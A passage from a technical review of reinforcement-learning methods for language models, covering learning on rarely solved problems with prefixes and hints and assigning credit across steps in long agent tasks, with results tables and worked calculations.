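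The base model's pass rate on these problems was low but not zero. When the researchers measured it again, 0.57% of its attempts passed. A problem with that pass rate has a 48% chance of remaining unsolved after 128 attempts. In 16 attempts the base model solved 7.4% of the problems, close to the 8.7% expected if they all had the same pass rate, so the rare successes were spread over many problems. Plain reinforcement learning therefore had some successful attempts to learn from, unlike in the star-graph experiment.

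Qu and colleagues first tried to make the model explore more. They added a bonus for higher entropy in the choice of tokens, but entropy rose out of control early in training, and the number of problems with at least one success stayed close to that of plain training. They also relaxed the clipping limit on updates so that rare successes could have a larger effect. Entropy rose again, and no more problems became solvable. They explain that a single large step towards an unusual response takes probability away from the model's preferred tokens without teaching it the whole response, so the model becomes less certain and its attempts more random.

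Rewarding the model for at least one success in k attempts gave worse results as k increased. This objective cannot produce a first success. When an attempt succeeds, the objective also narrows the gap in reward between that attempt and the failed ones, to preserve variety.

The next experiments added easy problems, which the base model solved about 30% of the time. The table shows the percentage of the 256 hard problems that the model solved, with and without the solution prefixes described below:

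| Training problems | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@1 with prefixes in training | pass@16 with prefixes in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | | |
| 256 hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 15.5 | 42.5 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 14.3 | 38.9 |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 14.0 | 36.4 |

Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving where it already earns reward. Because all tasks share parameters, progress on one can hold back another. This is plausible given the size of the gradients. Without division by the standard deviation, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.21 for a problem with a pass rate of 30% and 0.0057 for one with a pass rate of 0.57%. The easier problem's factor is 37 times larger, so if the two problems pull the parameters in different directions, the easier one largely determines how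 they change. Zhou found a related loss on problems that the base model rarely solved.

A simpler explanation for part of the drop is that a training run of the same length may visit each hard problem less often, since the hard ones make up only a fifth of the set once 1,000 easy problems are added. The scores fit this explanation in one respect. Going from 256 to 1,000 easy problems cut pass@1 on the hard set from 8.2% to 2.2% but left pass@16 about the same. The model could still solve about as many hard problems given 16 attempts, but each attempt was less likely to succeed.

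A smaller experiment separates the two causes better. The researchers trained a model on one hard problem and one easy problem, which was either closely related to the hard one or unrelated. They measured relatedness by comparing numerical representations of the two texts, and chose easy problems that the base model solved about equally often. The model learned the hard problem much more slowly when the easy one was unrelated. A smaller share of visits cannot explain that difference, because the hard problem was paired with just one easy problem in both cases.

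*POPE* gives conflicting accounts of whether the related problem helped. The main text describes slightly faster learning than with the hard problem alone, but a figure caption describes learning that took many more training steps. Only the main text's account would be evidence that an easier mathematics problem can help a model learn a hard one.

Adding easy problems interfered with learning on the hard ones but improved the model overall. In the runs without prefixes, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 49.6% after training on hard problems alone, 57.2% with 256 easy ones added and 61.9% with 1,000.

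### Reconciling the two experiments

These results conflict less than they seem to. Some easy tasks in the star-graph experiment also failed to help, because the model could solve them by a different method. The easy problems in *POPE* were ordinary mathematics problems chosen for their pass rate, not for sharing steps with particular hard problems. Both results are consistent with the dot product above. An easier task helps if practising it makes the hard task's successful responses more likely, and a similar subject or a suitable pass rate doesn't guarantee this.

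The starting points also differ. The star-graph model started with no successes, so an easier task could not make its results worse. Qu and colleagues' model had rare successes that training could reinforce. It reached 13.6% without any help, so easy problems were useful only if they led to a higher score.

Training on easier mathematics problems can also help a model solve harder ones, even when the easier problems aren't exact smaller versions of the harder ones. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 2,000 competition problems, 93% of which the model had solved at least once in 64 attempts. On 22 new problems that it had failed in all 64 attempts, accuracy rose from 0.6% to 23.9% with GRPO alone. Those 22 problems are a small sample, and the model may have failed some of them only because its responses exceeded the limit of 8,192 tokens. Still, the result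 is evidence against a general rule that training on easy problems keeps a model from learning to solve hard ones.

A direct test would use one model and one set of hard problems, including some with no observed successes and some with a few. For each hard problem, the researchers would write an easier version that needs the same steps, and find an unrelated problem that the model solves as often as the easier version. Every run would get the same number of attempts at the hard problems. If the easier versions helped and the unrelated problems did not, the two studies would agree. If both kinds slowed learning on hard problems with a few initial successes, the starting pass rate would be the better explanation.

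### Starting from part of a solution

*POPE*'s remedy is to show the model the beginning, or prefix, of a solution written by a person. For each hard problem, the researchers tried prefixes of several evenly spaced lengths and kept the shortest one from which the base model succeeded at least once. If none worked, they used a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half of the hard training examples included the prefix and an instruction to build on it, and the other half showed the problem alone.

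The model writes its own continuation of the prefix, and training reinforces or discourages only the tokens in that continuation, so the model does not have to imitate text that it would almost never write. When Qu and colleagues instead used supervised fine-tuning on the full human solutions, accuracy on the hard problems reached only 2.0%, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. Fine-tuning on the prefixes followed by the model's own successful continuations gave 5.1% accuracy on the hard problems, still well below plain reinforcement learning.

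Qu and colleagues give two reasons why practice with a prefix helps even when the model later has to get through the opening by itself. First, the model learns to finish the problem from a good intermediate point, so a later attempt without the prefix only has to reach a similar point to earn reward. Second, reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so they rework parts of the prefix in their own words and practise from points closer to the start.

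To test this, the researchers changed the instruction to forbid the model from repeating or referring to the prefix. The model then solved more problems with the prefix but fewer without it, as the explanation predicts. The new instruction may also have changed the responses in other ways.

With prefixes, pass@16 on the hard problems rose by about ten points when the model trained on hard problems alone, and easy problems did much less damage. The model had trained on the problems used for these scores, so the scores show that it learned those problems but not that it became better at hard problems in general. The gains on new problems were smaller and less consistent. Prefixes added between 0.1 and 3.5 points on AIME 2025, depending on the mixture, and between 0.9 and 6.8 points on the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which is usually harder.

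### Hints, teachers and worked answers

Other methods also show the model extra information during training and remove it for testing. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its own hints, while Xia and colleagues train a second model to write them. Zhu and Han reveal part of a stronger model's reasoning and gradually withdraw it. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds a correct answer and a wrong one to the prompt.

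| Method | Outside information | Gain over GRPO on tests without help |
|---|---|---|
| Solution prefixes (Qu and colleagues) | Human or other reference solutions | 0.1 to 3.5 points on AIME 2025, 0.9 to 6.8 on HMMT 2025 |
| Self-written hints (Liao and colleagues) | Reference solutions | 1.2 to 2.0 points on six mathematics benchmarks |
| Hints from a trained model (Xia and colleagues) | Reference solutions and a second model | 2.7 and 3.1 points on the same six benchmarks |
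| Withdrawn teacher steps (Zhu and Han) | A stronger model and checkable answers | 2.7 and 3.0 points on nine benchmarks |
| Worked answers in the prompt (Lee and colleagues) | A stronger model and checkable answers | 4.8 and 2.8 points on 16 image benchmarks, for the two smallest models |

The gains come from different models, tasks and budgets, so the table isn't a ranking of the methods. The table does show that some of the benefit usually remains after the help is removed. All of these methods still need outside information, even the one based on self-written hints.

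### Self-written hints

In SAGE, a method from Liao and colleagues, the model first attempts a problem several times without a hint. If every attempt fails, the model writes a short plan from a reference solution, leaving out the full working, and tries again with the plan in the prompt as a hint. If every attempt fails again, it writes a more informative plan, up to a third level. The prompt no longer includes a hint once the model can solve the problem without one. Over a run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, fewer and fewer problems required hints.

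Who wrote the hints seems to matter. In the same comparison, hints from GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, gave average scores 0.1 to 0.4 points below plain GRPO, though that test also used a different hinting method. Timing matters too. On about 4,500 problems that had never produced a success, hints written during training gave results two points better than choosing from ten hints written beforehand. A hint that suits the model at the start may reveal too much once the model has improved.

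The update also has to take the hint into account. When Liao and colleagues instead treated successful hinted responses as answers to the problem without the hint, which is how developers test the model, average accuracy fell from 59.2% to 56.5%. Without the hint, the response can be one that the model would hardly ever write, and large updates towards such text make training unstable.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct never produced a correct attempt on 40.2% of the training problems with GRPO. With SAGE, which can give the model a plan based on the solution as a hint, the share was 30.0%. These figures measure the share of problems that gave no signal. Because successes with hints count as correct, the model may be unable to solve a larger share unaided.

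SAGE took 2.3 times as long as GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A lighter version, which chooses the hint level based on the previous pass through the data, took 1.2 times as long and scored 0.2 to 1.1 points higher than GRPO. The comparisons match training steps, not time, so plain GRPO might have closed part of the gap given the same computation.

### Does success with a hint carry over?

Xia and colleagues give a formal answer for a single hint. Let p_h be the pass rate with the hint and p the pass rate without it. For a correct response written with the hint, compute how much more likely the hint made it, as a difference in log-probability. The average over correct responses is the hint reliance, ρ. Then

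p ≥ p_h e^(−ρ).

If half the attempts with a hint pass and the reliance is 2, the model would pass at least 6.8% of the time without the hint. If the reliance is 10, this minimum falls to about 0.002%.

The formula behind this bound also gives a minimum for hint reliance, which equals log(p_h/p) plus a term that is never negative. A hint that raises the pass rate from one in 10,000 to one in two must therefore have a reliance of at least 8.5. When a hint lets the model often solve a nearly impossible task, the model's successful responses must be much less likely without the hint. A developer can avoid only the reliance above this minimum, for example by choosing a hint that names a strategy over one that carries out the decisive calculation.

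The bound applies to the model before the update. It doesn't predict how much the unaided model will improve after training on the hinted responses, so the argument for low reliance also depends on the experiments.

In their method, HiLL, the second model receives the problem, a failed attempt and the reference solution, and writes four hints. The model in training makes eight attempts with each usable hint. The hint writer earns more reward for a hint that is likely to produce a mixed group, and less if the correct responses rely heavily on the hint. In practice, Xia and colleagues divide this measure of reliance by the length of the response. This keeps long responses from dominating, but it loses the guarantee. For example, a reliance of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over a thousand tokens.

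Two hints for the same geometry problem illustrate the trade-off. The hint written with the penalty for reliance was 18 words of advice to express the intersection through a parameter and then eliminate that parameter. The pass rate with this hint was 13%. The hint written without the penalty used 108 words to set up the coordinates and specify which equations to write. It raised the pass rate to 38%, but left less of the problem for the model to solve.

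The penalty raised the final model's average by 0.9 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 1.5 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in tests without hints. This supports the idea that reliance matters, although Xia and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run. The comparison with GRPO is less direct because they took the GRPO scores from Liao and colleagues' paper. The method's training steps also took, on average, 3.8 times as long as GRPO's for the Llama model and 2.6 times as long for the Qwen model.

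### Withdrawing a teacher's help

Zhu and Han measured directly how much help a model needs. They took the 147 problems in their training set that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all of 64 attempts, and had the stronger DeepSeek-V3.2 write a solution in steps. They then showed the smaller model different shares of the solution and let it make eight attempts:

| Share of the teacher's steps shown | Problems solved in eight attempts |
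|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| 25% | 34.0% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 75% | 72.3% |
| 100% | 85.4% |

A quarter of the solution was enough to make about a third of the problems useful for training. With the full solution, 14.6% of the problems were still unsolved. The teacher had failed on 11 of the 147 problems (7.5%), which may account for about half of the unsolved ones.

The researchers trained on 128 of these problems and lowered the amount of help for each one separately. On each visit to a problem, their method draws a random number of teacher steps between zero and that problem's maximum, so a problem with a maximum of four steps gets no help on one visit in five. If at least half of the attempts pass, the number drawn becomes the new maximum. The maximum never rises, so a problem whose maximum reaches zero gets no more help. By the end of the run, about 60% of visits included no help, compared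 with about 40% for an earlier method that can restore help after failures.

After this training, the smaller model solved 31.8% of the 22 new problems it had never solved before, compared with 23.9% after GRPO on all 2,000 problems, a difference of fewer than two problems. The evidence from 90 AIME problems is stronger. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 57.8%, the GRPO model 60.0% and the model trained with gradually withdrawn help 70.0%. Copying the teacher doesn't explain the gain, because supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's full solutions to the same 128 problems averaged 39.8% across nine benchmarks, compared with 47.3% for the gradual method.

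The comparison with GRPO changes both the choice of problems and whether the teacher helps. It shows that training on 128 hard problems with help can work better than training on 2,000 mixed problems without it, but not how much the same help would add on the full set.

Lee and colleagues' method puts help in the prompt and does not withdraw it in stages. For a problem the model gets right less than half the time, they add one prompt containing a correct answer from a 27-billion-parameter teacher and a wrong answer from the model, without saying which is which. Another prompt lists the model's wrong answers and labels them as wrong. The original problem stays in the same training step, so the model also practises without help. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, gained the most. It trained on questions about images, but its average on ten text benchmarks also rose to 33.1%, compared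 with 28.7% for GRPO with the same schedule of repeated problems.

This is good evidence that practice with worked answers can improve results on tests without them. It is weaker evidence about tasks on which every attempt fails, because the method also applies to problems the model solves up to half the time, which supply a learning signal anyway.

### Splicing partial successes in long tasks

The methods so far concern mathematics or single questions. An agent that repairs software or browses websites may take fifty or more actions. A written solution is harder to use in these tasks because each action depends on how the previous ones changed the environment. Zhu and Han did not apply their method to such tasks.

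A developer can instead start the agent from a saved state that an earlier attempt or a person reached, so the agent only has to complete the rest of the task. If a task has fifty steps and the agent succeeds at each one 90% of the time, an attempt that starts halfway has a 7.2% chance of passing. At that rate, 45% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one pass, compared with 4% when attempts start from the beginning.

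Splicing helps most when the developer can recognise a good halfway state. The agent then needs about 14 attempts on average to reach that state and another 14 to finish from it, for a total of 28 half-length attempts. Completing the whole task in one go takes about 194 full-length attempts, because both halves must succeed in the same attempt and their chances multiply.

Qu and colleagues point to older reinforcement learning work on the same principle, including Go-Explore, which returns to states it has already discovered and continues from there. The developer must be able to restore the environment to an earlier state, which is easy for files in a container but hard for a live website. For language models, Xia and colleagues describe HiPO, which uses the opening steps of a rare success as a hint for further attempts. HiPO doesn't need a reference solution, but it does need that first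 success.

Success from saved states may not carry over to the full task here either. If splicing teaches the agent to complete each half 70% of the time, and its own first half ends in states like the saved ones, it will complete the whole task about 49% of the time, which is ample for ordinary training to continue. But if the saved states come from a person who works more tidily, the agent may learn to finish from states that it never reaches on its own. Mixing in attempts from the true start, as Qu and colleagues did with unaided problems, gives it practice in joining the two halves. These attempts also show whether the pass rate without help is rising.

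## What is lost when one reward covers a long attempt?

Because of the credit assignment problem, a model can learn very slowly from a task with long attempts, even if the task has a clear description, a reliable verifier and a pass rate near 0.5. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so all the steps become more likely after a pass and less likely after a failure, regardless of which steps caused the result.

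### Good steps in failed attempts

In the earlier task with fifty necessary steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time passes 7.7% of the time. A failed attempt contains on average 2.7 wrong steps and 47.3 right ones, and GRPO discourages all fifty. When an attempt passes, GRPO also reinforces its detours, such as opening three irrelevant files before repairing a fault.

These errors cancel in the long run, because right steps occur more often in passing attempts than wrong steps do. Without division by the standard deviation, the average advantage in the fifty-step task is +0.004 for a right step and −0.077 for a wrong step, so both signs are correct. But in any one attempt, a right step receives either +0.92 or −0.08, so its small positive average appears only over many attempts.

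### Fifty decisions, one of which matters

A simplified case shows how the number of attempts needed depends on their length. Suppose an attempt consists of T independent decisions between two options, and the model chooses each option half the time. Only one decision determines whether the attempt passes. Each decision has its own parameter, and the baseline is the pass rate of 0.5.

The gradient for a decision is the attempt's advantage times g, where g is +0.5 if the model chose option A and −0.5 if it chose B. The advantage is +0.5 for a pass and −0.5 for a failure. If option A is the right choice at the deciding step, a pass gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a failure gives −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25, so this decision always moves in the right direction. At an irrelevant decision, the product is +0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability, so it averages to zero. One attempt moves all T decisions equally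 far, but only the move at the deciding step is related to the task.

The squared signal is 0.25², or 1/16, and the T − 1 irrelevant decisions each contribute a variance of 1/16. Averaging over N attempts divides the noise by N, so the signal-to-noise ratio is N / (T − 1). The attempts needed for a given ratio grow in proportion to T − 1. If the deciding step goes right with probability p instead of 0.5, the number of attempts at which noise and signal are equal becomes

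[(1 − 2p)² + (T − 1)/4] / [p(1 − p)].

| Decisions per attempt | Attempts needed at a pass rate of 0.5 | Attempts needed at a pass rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 32 |
| 50 | 49 | 143 |
| 100 | 99 | 282 |

If each decision had its own parameters, the noise would do no harm on this task, because the irrelevant decisions don't affect the reward. The deciding step would improve as quickly among fifty decisions as it would alone. But in a language model the decisions share parameters, so random updates to one can disturb another, and a choice that is irrelevant to this task may matter in the next. Developers also often cap the length of an update, and the noise counts toward that cap. With fifty decisions, the useful part of a single-attempt update is 1/√50, or about 14%, of its length.

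The calculation also assumes that every irrelevant decision is equally uncertain. A token the model chooses with probability 0.99 contributes about 1/25 as much noise as a 50/50 choice, so a response of 10,000 tokens may contain far fewer than 10,000 effective decisions. The size of the signal also changes if several decisions influence the outcome.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, similarly estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse for a 100-turn attempt with a pass/fail reward than for a single response. The survey also cautions that length alone doesn't give a universal multiplier, because the variance also depends on the baseline, the attempts the policy produces and how the gradients of different actions vary together. The estimate is therefore best read as an illustration of the simplified case.

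### Single responses and agents with many turns

A solution to a mathematics problem is one uninterrupted piece of text. An agent takes turns with an environment, which returns a web page, a test result or an error message after each action. Zhang gives typical sizes for both:

| Setting | Turns | Tokens | Decision points |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 | 3–10 steps |
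| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more | 20–100 steps |
| Household tasks and online shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 | 5–20 turns |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more | 20–100 or more turns |

A hard mathematics problem can have as many decision points as a software task. The two differ more in what a developer can learn about each step. In mathematics, a checker can often determine whether a line follows from the one before, and the model can generate a new continuation from any point in its text. When an agent issues a search query, the query's value depends on what the search returns. Repeating an agent's step also requires restoring its environment, which isn't always possible.

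An agent's actions also vary more in how much they affect the outcome. Choosing the wrong tool can ruin an attempt, while poor formatting may have no effect, but GRPO assigns both the same advantage. And an action may fail for reasons the agent could not have known, such as a service being down, in which case penalising it discourages a sensible decision.

Zhang proves that a log of text, actions and rewards may not show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent works on one of two servers, chosen at random, and the log doesn't record which. The agent always sends command A on one server and command B on the other, and every attempt passes. Suppose also that only one of the commands would work on both servers. That command is better on average, but the log is the same whether it is A or B, so no method that uses only the log can assign credit correctly in both cases. To find out,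 someone has to restore the state and try the other command.

### Sampling continuations from intermediate states

The most direct remedy is to restore the states before and after a step, sample continuations from each, and credit the step with the change in success rate, as in VinePPO. If two of eight continuations pass from before the step and six of eight from after it, the credit is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5. This adds information because the verifier scores the extra continuations. Like the other methods in this section, it still needs some attempts or continuations to pass.

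With enough continuations, the method removes all the noise in the fifty-decision case, because an irrelevant decision leaves the chance of passing unchanged and so gets zero credit. With only four continuations per state, the credit for an irrelevant decision made before the deciding one still has half its original variance. Continuations are half the length of an attempt on average, so running four from each of fifty states takes as much sampling as 100 extra attempts. In this example, using that sampling for ordinary attempts would reduce the noise far more.

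To save compute, one can sample from only a few states and use the results to train a model that estimates the value of the others. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, can be trained this way. Zhang describes Math-Shepherd, which labels a step as correct if enough of its continuations reach the right answer and trains a model on these labels.

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to agents in *How Much, Then Where*. Their method, FACTOR, restores two intermediate states and samples four short continuations from each. A small addition to the model learns from the results to predict the value of any state. The credit for an action is the predicted value after it minus the predicted value before it, plus any reward received in between. FACTOR sets the first state's value to the attempt's baseline and the final state's value to zero, so the credits always add up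 to the advantage of the whole attempt.

If the predicted value of an intermediate state is 0.2 too high, the action before it receives 0.2 too much credit and the action after it 0.2 too little. These errors cancel in the total, which limits the damage, but the update still favours the wrong action. If the same prediction error recurs, more attempts will not correct the credit.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. They compared FACTOR with SERL, which starts from one advantage per attempt and adjusts it for each token. FACTOR scored 2.2, 2.4 and 4.2 percentage points higher, respectively, and did better in all nine comparisons of individual runs. It needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment, but only 1.25 times as much training time. When they trained SERL longer to match FACTOR's computation,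 it was still 1.6 points behind on ALFWorld and 1.8 on WebShop, so the extra computation explains only a small part of the gain.

In the ScienceWorld experiments, replacing separate credit for each action with equal credit for all of them lowered the score by 3.5 points. Shuffling the separate credits among actions lowered it by 4.0 points, so misplaced credit was no better than equal credit.

### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

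If several attempts in a group pass through the same state, the algorithm can compare what followed without sampling anything new. Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) groups the steps at which the agent saw exactly the same observation. Suppose four attempts reach the same product page in an online shop. Two select the right size before buying and pass, while two forget the size and fail. Their returns are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5, so selecting the size gets an advantage of +0.5 and forgetting it gets −0.5. GiGPO adds this step-level advantage to GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt.

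The comparison adds no verdicts from the verifier, but its baseline fits the current state. In the fifty-decision case, suppose that the tenth decision settles the outcome and later observations reveal which option the agent chose. All attempts that share a state after the tenth decision then have the same outcome, so the last forty decisions receive a step-level advantage of zero. The first nine still receive random pushes, because at those points the outcome still depends on the tenth.

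The method works only where states recur. Agents often see the same room or web page in different attempts, but two long mathematical arguments seldom contain the same text. Agents with different histories can also see the same thing. For example, two agents may reach the same locked door when only one has the key. The comparison then credits or penalizes their actions at the door for something that happened earlier.

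*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the question of how far to trust these step-level comparisons. Its method, GACA, calculates both advantages and mixes them in a different proportion at each step:

A = (1 − λ) A_attempt + λ A_step, with λ = min(0.5 + 0.25c, 1).

The score c measures how surprising the model's response was. It is the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens, divided by the average for all the responses in that attempt. A response of average surprise has c = 1 and λ = 0.75, and at c = 2 only the step-level advantage is used. The rationale is that the model might have acted differently where it was unsure, so its choice of action there is more likely to affect the outcome. In a test on 32 pairs of decisions, repeated sampling produced different actions 18% of the time at the more surprising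 decision in each pair and 10% at the other. This supports the link between surprise and varied actions, but not the claim that decisions with more varied actions have more effect on the outcome.

The main test compared several mixtures using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ALFWorld:

| Credit used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Attempt level only | 85.9% |
| Step level only | 84.6% |
| Best fixed mixture | 93.1% |
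| GACA | 96.9% |
| GACA with surprise scores shuffled within each attempt | 88.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from combining the two kinds of credit. Adapting the mixture adds 3.8 points, or about five of the 128 test tasks. This gain depends on assigning the weights to the right steps, since shuffled weights did worse than the best constant weight. The size of these differences is uncertain because GACA's result comes from one trained model, evaluated three times at the checkpoint with the highest success rate.

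### Judging steps in hindsight

In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (March 2026), Tan, Yang and colleagues assign credit by having the model judge its own actions after the attempt has ended. In the underlying theory, an action's credit depends on how much knowing the outcome changes the action's probability. If knowing that the attempt succeeded makes an action twice as likely, the action receives twice the credit.

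Their method, HCAPO, approximates this ratio in four steps:

1. Add the successful outcome to the prompt and calculate the probability that the model now gives to each action it took. The method averages the log-probabilities over the action's tokens, so long actions don't score lower merely because of their length.
2. Divide each action's score by the average score in the attempt, and limit the result to a fixed range.
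3. Multiply this ratio by the reward, discounted for the number of steps left.
4. Normalise the result within the group and add it, with a chosen weight, to GRPO's advantage.

If three actions have hindsight scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, and dividing each score by the average gives ratios of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The calculation takes about 8% of training time because the model only scores text it has already written.

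Dividing by the attempt's average departs substantially from the theory. An obvious action might have a probability of 0.99 with or without knowledge of the outcome. Its true ratio is 1, but HCAPO gives it 1.65 in an attempt with an average score of 0.6. HCAPO can therefore reward an action for being predictable instead of for contributing to success. If a failed attempt earns a reward of zero, the ratio has no effect, so hindsight doesn't help identify which steps went wrong.

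The method draws on what the model knows about the task but adds no outcomes from the verifier or the environment. That knowledge can be useful if the model recognises good actions more reliably than it chooses them. Zhang points out that knowing the outcome does not show whether an action contributed to it or the attempt was lucky, and that the method's scores need checking against attempts restarted from real states. Tan and colleagues set negative hindsight corrections to zero in successful attempts, so a useful step that the model undervalues loses its bonus but receives no penalty.

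The success rates below, in percent, are for Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 or 67.4 | 72.8 or 75.2 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| GACA | 96.9 | 98.2 | 81.0 | 83.6 |

HCAPO improves on GRPO by 13.8 points on ALFWorld and 7.7 on WebShop with the larger model, but its lead over GiGPO is at most one point, which is smaller than the variation between runs. The WebShop lead disappears if we use the higher of GiGPO's two published scores. These results are therefore weak evidence that hindsight works better than comparing matching states. HCAPO did shorten the average WebShop attempt to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO, which is consistent with giving less credit to unnecessary steps.

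The GRPO and GiGPO scores come from earlier papers, which especially affects the comparison with GACA. In GACA's own experiments, attempt-level credit alone reached 85.9% on ALFWorld with the smaller model, 13 points above the GRPO score in the table. More than half of GACA's 24-point gain over GRPO therefore comes from differences in training and evaluation, such as a longer run, rather than from finer credit.

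### Citations checked against other attempts

In ALFWorld, an attempt has at most 50 steps and the same rooms recur. Research questions that require dozens of searches are less regular. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for such tasks that builds on summaries. When the text of an attempt grows too long for the model to process, the model writes a summary, cites the earlier turns it identifies as sources of important evidence, and continues from the summary.

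A model could cite every turn to collect extra credit, so Self-Credit checks the citations against the other attempts in the group. It matches similar turns, for example searches that returned largely the same documents, and adjusts the advantage of each cited turn as follows:

| Where matching turns are cited | Effect on the turn's advantage |
|---|---|
| In at least two passing attempts and no failed ones | Largest increase in passing attempts |
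| In both passing and failed attempts | No change |
| In at least two failed attempts and no passing ones | Stronger penalty in failed attempts |
| In one passing attempt only | Ordinary increase |
| In one failed attempt only | No change |

Turns that the model doesn't cite keep the advantage that GRPO assigns them. The penalty for repeated failures weakens during training, to discourage useless searches early on and leave more room for exploration later.

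Yin and colleagues trained on 747 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which asks agents to find answers in a fixed collection of documents, and tested on the other 83. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| GiGPO | 26.1 | 38.2 |
| SUPO (summaries, uniform credit) | 32.1 | 36.9 |
| ECHO (selected turns kept and credited) | 32.1 | 41.4 |
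| Self-Credit | 40.6 | 47.0 |

The comparison with SUPO isolates the effect of credit assignment better than the one with GRPO, because GRPO could not shorten its context. Self-Credit leads SUPO by 8.5 and 10.1 points, or about seven and eight questions. It also helped a smaller model, Gemma4-E4B, which scored 39.2% on GAIA, a set of research questions, compared with 34.3% with GRPO. GiGPO scored only 13.3% on GAIA, so step-level credit that helps with household tasks can seriously hurt performance on other tasks.

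Self-Credit combines the model's opinion with patterns in the verifier outcomes it already has, without obtaining new ones. It assumes that each turn contributes independently, which is doubtful for research, where one search often supplies the name needed for the next. The citations are still informative. The smaller model's citations matched the searches that found relevant documents with an F1 score of 58%, compared with 41% for citing every turn and 33% for citing at random.

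Mistakes in these weights don't simply cancel. Suppose a group has two passes and six failures, and the model cites an irrelevant turn in two attempts chosen at random. Both attempts are failures 54% of the time and passes 4% of the time. Under uniform credit, without division by the standard deviation, the turn's average advantage is zero. If Self-Credit doubled the turn's advantage whenever both attempts failed or both passed, its total advantage over the two attempts would average −0.21. Sampling more groups would not remove this bias. Discouraging an irrelevant turn may do little harm and may even shorten attempts, but the same bias affects a good search if the model usually misreads its results.

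Tests that removed or changed parts of the method show that its details matter. Without the penalty for repeated failures, the 8-billion-parameter model searched too much, failed to settle on an answer and scored 26.5%, below GRPO. Using the citations without comparing attempts gave 28.9%, worse than uniform credit with summaries. Applying the weights to random turns gave 32.5%, about the same as SUPO.

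### Action tokens and reasoning tokens

Within a turn, an agent may write a long passage of reasoning and then a short command, such as "left". Only the command reaches the environment. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Resolving Action Bottleneck* that commands made up 3% to 15% of the tokens their models wrote, so when every token received equal credit, most of the update applied to the reasoning.

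They looked for the source of the training signal with a measure called token energy. Before choosing a token, a language model calculates a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. With f_v as the score of token v, the energy at that position is

E = −log Σ exp(f_v).

If one token has a very high score, the sum is large and the energy is low. The researchers interpret low energy as confidence and higher energy as uncertainty. They calculate energy with a frozen copy of the model so that the measure doesn't change during training. But energy doesn't purely measure uncertainty, because adding 5 to every score lowers the energy by 5 without changing the probabilities.

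He et al. sampled a group of attempts at each task, calculated the variance of the rewards, and averaged the energy separately over action tokens and reasoning tokens. They then compared reward variance with energy using Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the correlation was 0.537 for action tokens and close to zero for reasoning tokens. They call this concentration of the signal in action tokens the Action Bottleneck.

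The correlation shows that the model tends to be unsure how to act on tasks with mixed results. It compares tasks with each other, not tokens within an attempt, and the published result covers only one puzzle and one 3-billion-parameter model. It doesn't show that reasoning is unimportant, because the reasoning may determine the action that follows, and one crucial sentence would hardly affect an average over nearly 200 reasoning tokens.

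The stronger evidence comes from changing the weights. Their method, ActFocus, multiplies the advantage of reasoning tokens by a constant α below 1 and gives action tokens extra weight where energy is high. With α = 0.1, the action tokens' share of the total weight on Sokoban rises from about 4% to 29%, even without the extra weight. The table shows success rates at the end of training with PPO:

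| Task and model size | Uniform weights | ActFocus |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 3B | 26.2% | 37.5% |
| FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice), 3B | 16.6% | 27.0% |
| Sudoku on a 4×4 grid, 1.5B | 81.2% | 95.7% |
| WebShop, correct product bought, 3B | 22.7% | 36.7% |

PPO's second network already estimates a separate advantage for each token, so its gains come from adding weights to those estimates. The average gain was larger with GRPO, at 34.6 points, partly because several runs with uniform weights reached a good result and then got worse before training ended. On WebShop, weighting all action tokens equally gave 29.7%, so about half of the gain came from reducing the weight of reasoning and half from the energy measure. Putting too much emphasis on energy lowered the result to 25.4%.

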